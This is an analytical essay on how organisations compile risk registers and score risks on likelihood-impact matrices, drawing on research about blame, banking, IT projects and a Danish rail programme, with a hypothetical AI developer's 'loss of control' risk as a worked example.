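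The most dangerous entry for a company is therefore one that records a serious risk and a response that nobody carried out. Suppose Larkfield's register gives "monitoring" as the response to loss of control, but the company never pays for any. If a model then causes harm, the entry shows that the company knew about the risk and knew what it should have done. This problem seldom arises with data theft, because Larkfield can buy encryption and record the purchase, but it arises more often with misalignment and loss of control, because nobody can yet promise a response that works.

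Leaving a risk out of the register gives a company only limited protection, because courts also ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen. An AI developer would struggle to claim it had never heard of loss of control when an international scientific report discusses it at length. Leaving a risk out helps most when only insiders know about the danger, but those are the dangers a register is most useful for recording.

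Hood and Rothstein note that company boards normally discuss strategy in private, while governments face growing demands for openness. Officials who expect a newspaper to obtain their register have reason to write less frankly. Hood and Rothstein also fear that if public bodies copy companies' methods of limiting liability, they will release less information about their mistakes, making it harder to learn from them.

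### What it costs a manager to leave a risk out

Suppose that one risk manager at Larkfield decides what goes on the register and considers only her own position. Leaving a risk out will hurt her if the event happens while she is in the job and people then blame her for the omission. Her expected cost is:

chance of the event during her tenure × chance that people blame her for the omission × penalty

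Listing a risk can also hurt her if she has no credible mitigation. She may face an uncomfortable board meeting, a demand for a plan she can't supply, and legal danger from having put the risk in writing. This penalty equals 1, and all other penalties are in the same units. She lists a risk when the penalty for leaving it out would be larger than the penalty for listing it.

| Risk | Chance of the event | Chance of blame | Penalty | Cost of omission | Does she list it? |
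|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Loss of control | 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.02 | No |
| Loss of control, with new inputs | 0.1 | 0.9 | 20 | 1.8 | Yes |

The 0.5 probability for a data breach is about what Larkfield's 10% annual chance adds up to over six or seven years. Listing the breach would cost her less than 1 because she can point to encryption, but she would list it even at the full cost of 1. With the first set of inputs, loss of control falls short of being worth listing by a factor of 50.

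The first two rows have the same penalty, although loss of control might do far more damage. Her losses are capped, as Larkfield's payments are, and dismissal is close to the cap.

The new inputs change her decision only in combination. If the chance of the event rises to 0.1 and the chance of blame to 0.9 while the penalty stays at 10, her expected penalty for leaving the risk out is 0.9, which is still less than 1. If she still thinks the event has only a 1% chance, a 0.9 chance of blame and a doubled penalty bring the expected penalty to only 0.18. The penalty itself would then have to exceed 111 before she listed the risk. Threatening her with heavier punishment is therefore a weak remedy if she thinks the event won't happen while she is there.

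Fear of blame can thus push a catastrophic risk into the register as well as keep it out. It pushes the risk in when the manager thinks the event could plausibly occur during her tenure, people could trace the omission to her, and she would suffer badly for it. Incidents at other companies might raise her estimate of the probability. A broader definition of loss of control would also raise it, though the lesser events it added might carry smaller penalties. A colleague's written warning would make it harder for her to plead ignorance. A disaster elsewhere can also change what people have to answer for. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe a "frantic" effort to redesign accountability in US intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though they consider accountability "more mantra than panacea".

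Like the company, she may face blame before anything goes wrong. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that a reviewer will notice the missing entry, and the penalty is 5. Leaving the risk out then adds 2 to her expected penalty, which is enough for her to list it even with the first set of inputs. The probability of the catastrophe no longer matters much, because the reviewer can penalise her without waiting for one. Laws that punish omission work this way if somebody enforces them.

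Lowering the cost of listing a risk also makes inclusion more likely. When blame and probability have risen but the penalty has not, the cost of omission is 0.9, so she would list the risk if the cost of listing fell to 0.8. A board could lower the cost of listing by accepting entries that say "no reliable mitigation known" without treating them as a failure by the author.

The legal danger has the opposite effect. Suppose that, with the new inputs, if there is a loss of control, there is a 0.5 chance that people will use the entry to show she knew and did too little. Suppose also that this would cost her another 20. Her expected cost of listing the risk rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1, to 2. Her expected cost of leaving it out is 1.8, so she leaves it out after all.

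The example is simplified and its numbers are invented. It assumes that the manager can estimate the probabilities and weighs small chances of large losses in proportion, and that nobody can blame her after she leaves the company. It also assumes that the register entry does nothing to prevent the event. Real managers may care about the people at risk, and colleagues may overrule them. A manager who fears conflict today more than punishment in five years would give the distant penalty less weight than the formula does.

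The calculation also starts only once somebody has thought of the risk. Hood and Rothstein mention that the fault tree for the Chernobyl nuclear plant, a diagram of the ways the plant might fail, did not include engineers deliberately switching off all the safety systems. That omission may have had nothing to do with blame.

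## How likelihood and impact scores rank catastrophic risks

After recording a risk, an organization usually scores it on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The most common size is five by five, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the petroleum magazine JPT of research by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel. Staff rate the risk from 1 to 5 on each scale, and many organizations multiply the two numbers to get a score between 1 and 25. Each cell also has a colour. Green usually means the risk is acceptable, yellow that managers should watch it and reduce it if they can, and red that they must act.

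### A breach and a catastrophe on the same grid

Suppose an AI developer with weaker security than Larkfield's uses these invented bands.

| Score | Chance per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% or less | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Over 1%, up to 10% | Over $1 million, up to $10 million |
| 3 | Over 10%, up to 30% | Over $10 million, up to $100 million |
| 4 | Over 30%, up to 70% | Over $100 million, up to $1 billion |
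| 5 | Over 70% | Over $1 billion |

Suppose an AI company's staff think a data breach has a 50% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 million. They think losing control of a model has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $100 billion of damage.

| | Data breach | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Expected loss per year | $25 million | $1 billion |
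| Expected loss per year, counting no loss above $1 billion | $25 million | $10 million |

The breach scores more than twice as high, although its expected loss is one fortieth as large. Every loss above $1 billion gets an impact score of 5, so $100 billion of damage scores the same as $1.1 billion. With its damage capped at $1 billion, loss of control has an expected loss of only $10 million a year, less than the breach's. JPT describes a scale whose top band starts at $20 million. On that scale, a loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP, would score the same as a loss of just over $20 million.

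Lifting the cap would not correct the ranking by itself. If the developer added more bands, each ten times wider than the last, loss of control would score 1 × 6 = 6, still half the score of the breach. The money rises tenfold from one band to the next while the score rises by one, so multiplying the scores gives a very different result from multiplying the quantities. Safety guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority appears to multiply scores in the same way, according to a post published by Wolters Kluwer, an information company.

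Scores also depend on where the boundaries between bands fall. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the UK's National Risk Register, in which the top likelihood band starts at 25% and a 1% chance falls on the line between the second and third bands. With those bands, the breach would score 15 and loss of control would score 10 or 15, depending on which band staff chose. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel likewise found that small changes to the ranges could reorder a list of risks.

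A matrix can also overrate a catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of the same $100 billion loss has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, but the developer would score it 5, the same as the 1% chance.

### Whose losses the scale measures

A scale that ends at $1 billion may look reasonable to the developer's finance department, since a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the developer is worth $2 billion, its own expected loss from loss of control is at most $20 million a year, compared with $25 million for the breach.

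Nearly all of the $100 billion is harm to people outside the company, so the ranking is an error only if the register is supposed to cover that harm. A risk officer who bases the impact bands on how much the company could stand to lose excludes that harm, even without deciding to, and perhaps years before anyone proposes an entry for loss of control.

### Cox's results and the replies

Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. A matrix can place very different risks in the same category, which he calls "range compression", and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Two people may also give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to judge how severe an uncertain outcome is.

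He showed that a matrix can produce worse decisions than random choice when hazards' frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that severe hazards tend to be rare and frequent ones mild.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the proof with a two-by-two grid in which every hazard's frequency and severity add up to the same total. Suppose that total is 0.75 and "high" begins at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.3 and frequency 0.45 is low on both, so the grid rates it low risk, and its actual risk, the product of the two, is 0.135. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is rated medium because its frequency is high, yet its risk is only 0.065. With these numbers every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one, so a manager would rank them more accurately by tossing a coin than by using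 the grid.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and impact to be negatively correlated in many if not most uses of the risk matrix, because organizations have worked hardest to make the worst accidents rare. An AI developer's risks probably follow the same pattern, with small faults happening every day and catastrophes rarely or never.

The researchers tested whether a colour-coded risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for twelve infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. Risks in the green category differed by a factor of 1,000, but every infection in the higher yellow category had a higher calculated risk than every infection in the green one. The matrix rated smaller risks above larger ones only when the researchers added four data points generated from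 a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of those were rated yellow with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, although a virus rated green had an estimated risk of 10.

HIV was rated green despite its severity, because it infected only about one blood donor in a million. Vatanpour and colleagues think the absence of high risks probably reflects blood services' efforts to prevent them. A manager who cut donor testing because of the green rating might bring the danger back.

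Neither Cox nor Vatanpour and colleagues want to abolish the matrix. Cox recommends using it with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind each rating, while Vatanpour and colleagues would use the result to inform a decision but not to determine it. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, proposes logarithmic scales, on which each band is a fixed multiple of the one before, to separate hazards of very different sizes.

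Practitioners add that risk matrices have uses other than ranking. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that they prompt workshop discussion, which is sometimes worth more than the rating. In a later article he objects that critics examine poorly defined matrices apart from the information people put into them, much as a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose does not show how patients take it. That is a fair point about the proofs, but Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that they do.

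Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total and found that a matrix was not always better than a short text. Labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped people understand that the steps were unequal. *Which risk should I fix?*, the Winton Centre's leaflet on the work, reports that people using a redesigned matrix with unequal cells got 11 of 18 questions right. The UK government adopted the unequal cells for its 2020 National Risk Register.

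The matrix also serves as a first filter. Guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows staff to use it to decide which issues to treat first and which to leave aside for now. Closer analysis can later correct a rough score, but only for the risks that pass the filter. The developer in the example would drop loss of control at this stage and never analyse it more closely.

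### Loss data, owners and scores that fall

Familiar risks rank highly partly because of the arithmetic, but also because past losses provide evidence for estimates. Some organizations make a particular effort to collect this evidence. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) describes a bank, which Mikes calls Fraser, whose staff gathered loss records and ran simulations until they could quantify risks from tax and computer systems that had once seemed unmeasurable.

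A company's past record is little help in estimating the likelihood of events that have not happened. An event with a 1% chance per year has a 90% chance of not happening in ten years, and one with a 0.01% chance has a 99.9% chance. A company should therefore expect ten years without the event in either case, although for the same impact the expected losses differ by a factor of 100. The company has to rely on judgement, and a manager who prefers the lower figure can point to the clean record.

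A risk also needs somebody to argue for including it in the register. JPT reports that staff usually gather the information for a register in a joint meeting of the main parties. The head of information security will raise data theft, but a danger that arises between departments may have nobody to raise it. At a bank that Mikes calls Bank C, risk staff had not examined how losses in different regions could rise together. The head of country risk later said that they would have seen the danger earlier if the market risk, treasury and credit teams had been working as closely three years before. This is hindsight, but during the financial crisis the bank did create a committee to review risks across departments.

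Managers also like to show that their measures work. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists re-scoring a risk to show that a control is effective as one use of a matrix. Suppose the developer can pay either for encryption that cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to 10%, or for safety research that cuts the chance of loss of control from 1% to 0.5%. Encryption halves the breach's score, from 12 to 6, and saves $20 million a year in expected losses. The research saves $500 million but leaves the score for loss of control at 5, because 0.5% and 1% are in the same band. The developer would also have more trouble proving that the research worked, which would count against it under any method.

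Boards often see the result as a heat map, a coloured matrix with a mark for each risk. On the developer's map, the $50 million breach sits two columns from the $100 billion catastrophe. If the axis were drawn to scale, with the breach one centimetre from zero, the catastrophe would be 20 metres from zero. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also found published matrices in which some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

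### Banks that trusted numbers and banks that did not

Organizations that use the same tools can make different choices. Mikes studied seven banks between 2001 and 2010, mostly by interviewing risk staff, and attributes the differences to each bank's "calculative culture". Hansen's *Model Talk* (2021) defines the term as an organization's practices and norms for using data and models.

Mikes calls the senior risk officers at four of the banks quantitative enthusiasts. Those at Fraser judged their progress by how much of the bank's risk their models covered. The chief risk officer at Bank A included in his models loans that were similar enough to have a stable loss history. He told the board why expected losses had risen in the commercial bank, for example, but left the chief executive and the board to discuss what might happen if the whole environment changed.

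Bank A and another of the four, Bank B, lost heavily in the financial crisis. Bank B's director of risk methodologies blamed a "failure of creativity" rather than the models. He said he had not suggested that the board change course, because "it's not my job". Mikes observes that separating risk measurement from strategy decisions let the risk officers deflect criticism.

The risk officers at the other three banks were sceptical of models and used them mainly to spot trends. At the insurance business of one of these banks, Goethebank, committee meetings included 15 to 30 minutes of quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes on special issues that nobody could quantify. Goethebank's chief risk officer met his two most senior colleagues to discuss "the most dangerous things that could happen", and they reported on these to the board. The deputy chief risk officer of Bank E refused a loan to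 a sugar company with good finances because the business depended entirely on government subsidies. The subsidies later ended and the company failed.

The sugar company is weak evidence that judgement beats models, because people tell stories about the loans they were right to refuse. Seven banks with different businesses are also too few to show that scepticism made any of them safer. The banks don't fit neatly into two groups either. Bank C's chief risk officer, one of the enthusiasts, refused to put a figure on operational risk (losses from failed processes, people or systems), comparing the exercise to judging road safety by counting deaths. The interviews do show that a bank can calculate its measurable risks and still give its board's attention to the others.

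### Whether numbers are at fault

Goethebank's experience also supports the use of numbers. In 2002 its economic capital figures, which estimated the largest loss the bank was likely to suffer, showed a worsening trend in its insurance division's share portfolio. Managers acted only after the profit-and-loss account had worsened too.

A rough estimate can be enough to rank a catastrophe first. In the developer's register, loss of control has a larger expected loss than the breach as long as its yearly chance is above 0.025% ($25 million ÷ $100 billion). Staff who disagree over whether the chance is 0.1% or 10% would still rank the two risks the same way. Their disagreement could change the ranking only if some of them put the chance below 0.025%, or thought the damage would be much smaller.

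*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with scoring by ranks and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. But some quantitative methods, like matrices, don't distinguish between losses above a certain size. For example, economic capital at a 99% confidence level is the loss that a bank expects to exceed in only one year out of 100. If a disaster has a 0.5% chance per year and its loss would already exceed that level, the figure stays the same whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

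Replacing the scores with words doesn't remove the bias. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings even after long reflection, and traced the disagreement to the assessors' beliefs and views of the world. Those beliefs would shape a written description just as easily. A manager who writes that loss of control is "remote" and that the company "monitors it closely" has a defensible entry that nobody can compare with a breach. If she has to write a 1% probability and a $100 billion loss, readers can calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and compare it with the expected loss from a breach.

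Bank E's risk officers could rely on judgement without figures partly because they had to approve every large loan. A risk officer who can't stop a launch may need figures to be heard, though figures don't guarantee it. At Fraser, the economic capital team proposed a new method that would have charged the bank's fastest-growing and most profitable unit for more risk. The unit attacked the method and the team leader's motives for two years, until he and his team left the bank. His successor, who had worked in that unit, introduced a method that made no radical change for any division.

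## Field studies of risks left out of registers

A risk matrix can only misrank risks that somebody has already put in the register. Some researchers have studied the earlier step of deciding which risks to enter. They interviewed project managers about risks the managers had ignored, sat in on the meetings that approve entries, or counted the entries in finished registers. Most of this work concerns IT and construction projects or universities. Projects suit researchers because each one has a budget, an end date and a register that a small group of people maintains.

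### Why IT managers ignored risks they knew about

Kutsch and Hall (2010), in *Deliberate ignorance in project risk management*, interviewed 17 IT project managers and one IT consultant, each about a single project. The projects ranged from a week's work costing £8,000 to a ten-year programme costing about £1 billion. Kutsch and Hall chose projects whose managers had faced extreme difficulties with risk, because they expected these cases to reveal more than typical ones.

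The study started from Smithson's classification of ignorance, which separates information that is missing or wrong from information that people have but treat as irrelevant. People may treat a risk as irrelevant because they consider it off topic, can't agree whether it is real, or regard it as taboo.

One manager's team left out some risks as off topic because others were easier to handle. The team looked for "risks that were easily identifiable, but didn't actually have serious consequences". The manager explained that if a lorry doesn't arrive, you send another, and that is simple to write down. Problems with people were harder to put into words.

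People disagreed because they had different interests as well as different evidence. One manager worried about the quality of a telephone system because the company's name was on the customer's phone, while a partner firm whose name was not on it worried less. In another project, competing consultancies that had to work in one consortium did not trust each other, and the client suspected them of hidden agendas. Kutsch and Hall argue that people who distrust each other's warnings tend to settle on risks that are clear and easy to measure. If so, a register could fill with measurable risks because those are the only ones the people compiling it can agree on.

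The taboos arose mostly while firms were bidding for work. "I didn't want to be the doomsayer in the euphoric preliminary phase," one manager said. Another said the team would probably have identified risks but could never have told the client, because a rival might then have won the contract. These managers were protecting themselves, but they feared losing business more than being blamed.

In the interviews, Kutsch and Hall also found a reason that was not in Smithson's classification, which they call "suspension of belief". Managers accepted that a risk was real but saw no point in spending money on it before it happened. One of them thought the team "could get round it somehow". This can be a sensible policy for a late lorry, where waiting does little harm and somebody can fix the problem afterwards, but it is a poor one for harm that nobody can undo.

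Kutsch and Hall list the reasons they found in each project. Risks were off topic in seven projects, disputed in six and taboo in five, and belief in them was suspended in six. Three projects showed none of these. The counts are rough. One manager is quoted on disagreement, taboo and suspended belief, but the list gives only suspended belief for that project. The counts also can't be used to estimate how common the reasons are among IT projects in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for problems. Kutsch and Hall acknowledge that a project's sponsor might have given a different account from its manager.

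Taboo is the hardest of these reasons to study by interview. The research note *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* points out that people who are suppressing information are unlikely to discuss it with a researcher. In one of its examples, a participant in a study of whistleblowing read a draft, withdrew consent and threatened to sue if the material appeared. In another, a whistleblower at an organization involved in tax evasion talked at length about high staff turnover and missing files instead of naming the fraud. The count of five projects with taboos is therefore probably too low. A register entry about staff turnover may also be as close as someone dared come to reporting a more serious risk.

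### Where known risks drop out

Cranfield University's *bridging the risk gap* summarizes research on the risks behind critical events in projects. The researchers judged that 98% of those risks were knowable in advance. Managers failed to identify 6% of the knowable risks. They ignored 18% of the risks they identified when making their assessments, often because those risks were hard to measure, and took no active measures against 28% of the risks they assessed.

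Out of 100 knowable risks, managers would therefore miss 6, dismiss about 17, leave about 22 without a response and manage about 55. They would have identified most of the risks they didn't manage, so an entry in a register is weak evidence that anyone acted on the risk.

These percentages probably make risk management look worse than it is. The researchers started from events that had become critical, so the sample leaves out risks that managers prevented from causing such events. The 98% figure also depends on judgements made after the event, when a risk looks more knowable than it did before. Identification may be a larger problem with new technology, because managers recognize familiar risks most easily.

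### Inside the meetings of a Danish rail programme

In 2009 the Danish parliament funded a €3.2 billion programme to replace all the country's railway signals. The old ones caused about 39,000 train delays a year. The government made risk management a condition of its approval, hoping to avoid the cost overruns of earlier projects. Rail Net Denmark, the state-owned body that manages the tracks, hired a group of consultancy firms to run it.

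In *Risk Management in large Danish public capital investment programmes*, Themsen (2014) studied how people in the programme made a risk register. From late 2009 to 2012 he sat in on risk meetings, took more than 300 pages of notes and carried out 15 interviews. The risk consultants organized the meetings and operated a database that everyone could see on a screen. Each entry had to name a definite cause, an uncertain event and an effect on the programme's objectives. The person responsible for the risk then chose a likelihood and an impact on cost, time or punctuality.

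At one meeting, a consultant from the team writing the operating rules warned that train companies might not finish their drivers' guidelines before the new signals came into use. Drivers would then be unable to interpret the signals, and all train traffic in Denmark would stop. The head of the team added that the companies were unwilling to act and only the National Safety Authority could force them to. The risk consultant asked whether this was "just stakeholder management" and recorded the cause in one sentence. The team's consultant felt the sentence missed the complexity of the problem and had him add a clause about the deadline. The risk consultant typed the effect as "Delays and increased costs", and nobody commented.

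This risk did get into the register, with a high rating. For the Copenhagen suburban lines, the team's consultant proposed a probability of 20% to 65%, which the programme called "highly likely". But the entry did not mention that the trains might stop or that the programme could not prevent it. It described the effect on the programme instead of the effect on passengers.

Themsen observed meetings decide on about 560 uncertainties. They accepted about 440 and left about 120, or roughly one in five, out of the register. He calls the accepted ones "pure risks" and those rejected after disagreement "impure risks". The 440 include reassessments of existing risks, so the rejection rate for new proposals was probably higher. Participants considered the rejected risks relevant, but not all of them were necessarily serious.

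### What the meetings rejected

*Risk management and uncertainty in infrastructure projects* (Harty, Themsen and Tryggestad, 2014) describes a project manager on a rail programme who distrusted a new supplier because he knew from experience that it made mistakes. Those at the meeting left this risk out of the register because he could not justify it in the form the system required. Two years later the supplier made a design error that left the signalling hardware too heavy. Several trains had to stop running, and the programme nearly needed a reduced timetable.

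The story is persuasive partly because the manager turned out to be right. A fair test would also count the suspicions that came to nothing, since a register that accepted every manager's doubts about every supplier might be useless. It is also odd that the required format kept this risk out, because the risk fits it well enough: "As a result of the supplier's poor record, a design error may occur, which would lead to delays." Harty and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a demand for validated knowledge, which a manager with a bad feeling about a supplier doesn't have.

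In the other example, a safety manager wanted to raise the impact rating of an existing risk, and the head of a subproject thought the higher rating was absurd. They argued until the subproject head realized that the safety manager was thinking of the effect on train operations after the programme had finished. The subproject head explained that only effects on the programme's own objectives and capital budget counted, and the discussion ended when a risk consultant confirmed this rule.

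The supplier's unreliability was hard to prove, but the risk to later operations was outside the programme's scope, so measuring it better would not have got it into the register. Train operators might have recorded the same risk in their own registers, in which case the rule would have been a reasonable division of labour. But the programme's design choices created the risk, and the people making those choices would not see it in their register.

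Getting a risk onto the register did not guarantee protection either. The programme had recorded the possibility that a large contractor might fail. Eliminating that risk would have meant preparing contracts with other firms at a cost of millions, which seemed extreme when nobody expected a failure. When the contractor Pihl & Son went bankrupt, spare time in the schedule absorbed the delay, but the programme still had to pay for finding a replacement. The entry was therefore of some use, though Harty and colleagues question whether the investment in risk management reduced any costs in this case.

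### Falling numbers and blame

Themsen reports that project managers using the rail register wanted help thinking about their work and hardly cared whether the total risk value rose. The finance ministry and the National Audit Office, however, read a rising total as a sign that the programme was less likely to meet its objectives. Anyone who added a newly discovered risk therefore made the programme look worse to its supervisors. According to several key participants cited by Harty and colleagues, the figures were meant more to show falling values than to be checked against the 30% reserve in the budget.

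Themsen found no evidence of blame avoidance, although this looks like a typical setting for it, and he left blame out of his study. The exclusions he saw came from the form, the database and the rules about scope. A register can apparently omit risks that staff consider relevant without anyone trying to protect themselves.

Blame may still have influenced the system's origins. The audit office had criticized the transport ministry for weak monitoring, and the finance ministry wanted to avoid another scandal like the overspending on a new building for Danish Radio. Themsen also entered the programme with the permission of Rail Net Denmark's chief executive, so staff might have been more careful about what they said in front of a researcher.

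In *The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies*, an article developed from this work, Themsen and Skærbæk (2018) argue that the rejected risks led to a "false sense of security" about the programme's objectives. The programme had to keep adjusting its tools to make the framework's predictions come true. Those adjustments also protected the framework from criticism, because people could blame a failure on a tool and fix the tool without questioning the framework.

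A researcher who sits in on meetings can see how wording changes and who makes the final decision, details that managers may forget or tidy up in an interview. But Themsen studied a pilot scheme for new government rules, and later programmes may have avoided its mistakes. He also relied on actor-network theory, which treats tools such as databases as participants in events alongside people, so he was likely to find that the tools mattered. Because the consultants and their database were part of the same process, the case can't show how much each contributed.

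### A hospital budget "made of stone"

Harty and colleagues also studied Denmark's hospital building programme, which had 16 projects and a total budget of 42 billion kroner. After one of the largest projects reported a significant risk of going 1.2 billion kroner over budget, the health ministry required quarterly reports with traffic-light ratings for budget, time and quality.

A risk manager on one of the projects, which would take about ten years, told the researchers that nobody knew whether it would come in below budget or cost twice as much. The manager was more troubled by the fixed budget, which was treated as if "made of stone". If a new technology cost more to install but would save money once the hospital opened, the project could not get the extra money, even with flawless calculations to prove the saving. The manager thought the system had more to do with bureaucratic control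 than with the quality of the future hospital.

The manager's complaint suggests that registers do not always favour what people can measure. The long-term benefit was measurable but did not count because it fell outside the sum the project had to account for. Auditors had helped to create the pressure to stay within that sum by urging the regions that owned the hospitals to keep to their budgets. In 2013 the National Audit Office shifted its emphasis to costs over a hospital's lifetime, but it accepted that regions could only choose solutions that fit the fixed budget.

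Harty and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in risk management that people know most of what matters when they write the plan, and that their job afterwards is to keep to it. On a long project, staff learn much of what they need to know while doing the work. They may discover that the plan itself is wrong, which is hard to record in a register of threats to the plan.

### English universities and their reputations

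Universities have no agreed way to say when teaching or research, their main work, has failed. *The risk university* examines a limited set of registers from across the full range of English universities. The registers could not capture teaching and research directly, so universities recorded proxies that managers could connect to decisions. Reputational risk was a category that could hold almost any problem.

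*Reputational risk as a logic of organizing* traces reputational risk to bodies that rank universities, and suggests that their rankings also encourage more defensive and legalistic management. For example, a university worried about poor teaching might record the risk as "a fall in the league tables". That entry gets senior managers' attention, but the easiest way to deal with it may be to improve the figures used in the ranking without changing the teaching.

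However, the label does not show what the author was worried about. One lecturer may write "reputational damage" out of concern for the university's image, while another may write it because the form has no place for "our students are learning less". Counting both as secondary risk would make the university look more defensive than it is. Researchers would need to interview the people who wrote the entries to tell these cases apart.

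Describing a policy in terms of risk can also add entries to a register. In *Risk as a mode of organising*, Soin, Huber and colleagues (2016) investigated how one British research university turned a policy for improving doctoral supervision into several risks.

### Counting what is in the register

Studies that count the entries in risk registers are rarer than anecdotes about registers. *Categorizing risks in seven large projects* (Krane, Rolstadås and Olsson, 2010) sorted risks by the kind of objective they threatened. Operational objectives concern what a project delivers, such as a road finished on time, while strategic objectives concern its purpose, such as shorter journeys or fewer accidents. *An empirical analysis of project risk in a time perspective* (2011), by the same researchers, found that seven large projects concentrated on operational risks and on threats instead of opportunities,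 and did so more towards the end of construction.

Of the studies discussed here, this comes closest to a test of drift, since it follows registers over time and applies fixed categories to them. But the drift has an innocent explanation. Once a road is half built, the choice of road has already been made, and the remaining work is mostly finishing it. The finding also concerns change over the life of a project, so it does not show that a register started in 2010 would lean further towards operational risks than one started in 2000.

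The split between operational and strategic risks also doesn't match the split between secondary and primary risks. An operational risk such as a bridge collapse could kill people as well as threaten the delivery of a project, while a strategic risk might concern only the owner's profits. A count of operational entries therefore can't show how defensive a register is. It does suggest that the people who run projects record threats to delivery more readily than threats to the project's purpose, as one would expect from the Danish rules about scope.

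Inconsistent registers make risks difficult to count. Kok (2026), in a master's thesis at Delft, analysed registers that Dutch public construction projects had drawn up before building started. The registers were written inconsistently and often did not make the link between a cause and the planned response explicit. A researcher may therefore put the same danger in different categories because two projects describe it differently. Kok's thesis deals with how people write down risks, not with which ones they leave out. The most detailed observations of exclusion, from the Danish rail meetings, are more than a decade old.

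### Four ways to lose a risk

Together the studies describe four main ways a known risk can fail to reach the register or the people who could act on it, each of which leaves different evidence.

| Mechanism | Example | Who knows about the omission | What documents might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of handling | IT staff list late lorries instead of problems with people | Staff who noticed the harder risk, if any did | Many technical entries and few others |
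| Disagreement | Partners differ over the quality of a telephone system | Everyone in the discussion | Minutes of an unresolved argument |
| Taboo | Bidders keep risks from a client | Those who kept quiet | Nothing, or a strangely mild entry |
| Expert gatekeeping | Risk consultants apply the rules on form and scope | The person who raised the risk and the consultants | A rejected proposal or altered wording |

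The mechanisms often work together. In the Danish meetings, disagreement over a risk gave the consultants a reason to step in, and they settled it by citing the database's requirements. This favoured risks that were easy to describe. A neutral gatekeeper might still help a consortium like the one Kutsch and Hall describe, where the partners would not believe each other. Without some gatekeeping, a register could grow so long that nobody reads it.

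Each mechanism would need its own solution. Permission to write vague entries might have helped the rail manager who distrusted a supplier, but it would not have helped the safety manager whose concern was out of scope or a bidder afraid of losing a contract.

None of these studies looked at an AI developer, so applying them to Larkfield is guesswork. If it adopted the Danish form, its safety researchers would have to fill in the blanks in the sentence "as a result of [definite cause], staff may lose control of a model, which would lead to [effect on our objectives]". They might not be able to name a single definite cause. If the company's objectives mentioned only revenue and launch dates, they would record the effect as "delays and increased costs".

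Taboo seems less likely to keep the whole subject of loss of control out of the register, because AI developers discuss it in public. A warning about one particular model a few weeks before its launch is more like a warning during a bid, when everybody wants good news. Gatekeeping would depend on who ran the register. The Danish consultants were experts in risk management who applied a standard method to other people's knowledge of railways. At Larkfield the safety team might run the database itself, and then the lawyers could be the ones who struggled to get an entry accepted.

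## Does managing secondary risk displace attention to primary risk?

A risk left off the register may still get plenty of attention from people who don't use the register. Power's complaint goes beyond such omissions, because he thinks defensive work takes people away from the danger itself. This crowding-out argument requires that attention is scarce, that work on secondary risk competes for it with work on primary risk, and that the secondary concern directs effort away from preventing the primary harm. If both concerns call for the same work, a company that fears a lawsuit has a selfish reason to prevent the accident.

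### Whose time is scarce

A company can hire more people, so new compliance work doesn't have to reduce its safety work. Legal pressure may even increase the total effort spent on risk. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) reports that American banks used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in their annual statements in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. Between those years, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. But a word count doesn't show how much time banks spent on risk, and lawyers may have added many of the words.

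Spending more money doesn't always free up the time of the right people. Suppose that only four engineers at Larkfield understand the system that monitors its models. Together they work 160 hours a week and spend 40 of them answering questions from auditors, lawyers and insurers. Hiring more lawyers wouldn't free any of those hours and may bring more questions. Training a fifth engineer would help eventually, but would first take some of the other four's time.

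Even so, the 40 hours may not have come out of safety work. If the engineers would otherwise have spent them on new features, answering the lawyers' questions took time from product development, and the public was no less safe. To show crowding out, a researcher has to know how people would otherwise have used the time.

### Work that serves both purposes

The risk manager David Rowe largely agreed with Power in *Is risk management dangerous?*, a sponsored article written soon after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. He dismissed complaints from line managers who want to run their units undisturbed, but he thought Power's worry about defensiveness applied to whole institutions as well as to the experts inside them.

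Rowe's main example is Y2K, the fear that older software would fail when the year 2000 began. He says most people close to the systems thought a modest effort would reduce the problem to small faults that staff could fix as they arose. Companies spent heavily on testing and certification anyway, because no company could risk a visible failure. A firm that had spent £30 million could say afterwards that it had taken the problem seriously. Rowe says that even places that did little had no major problems, so he considers much of the spending a waste.

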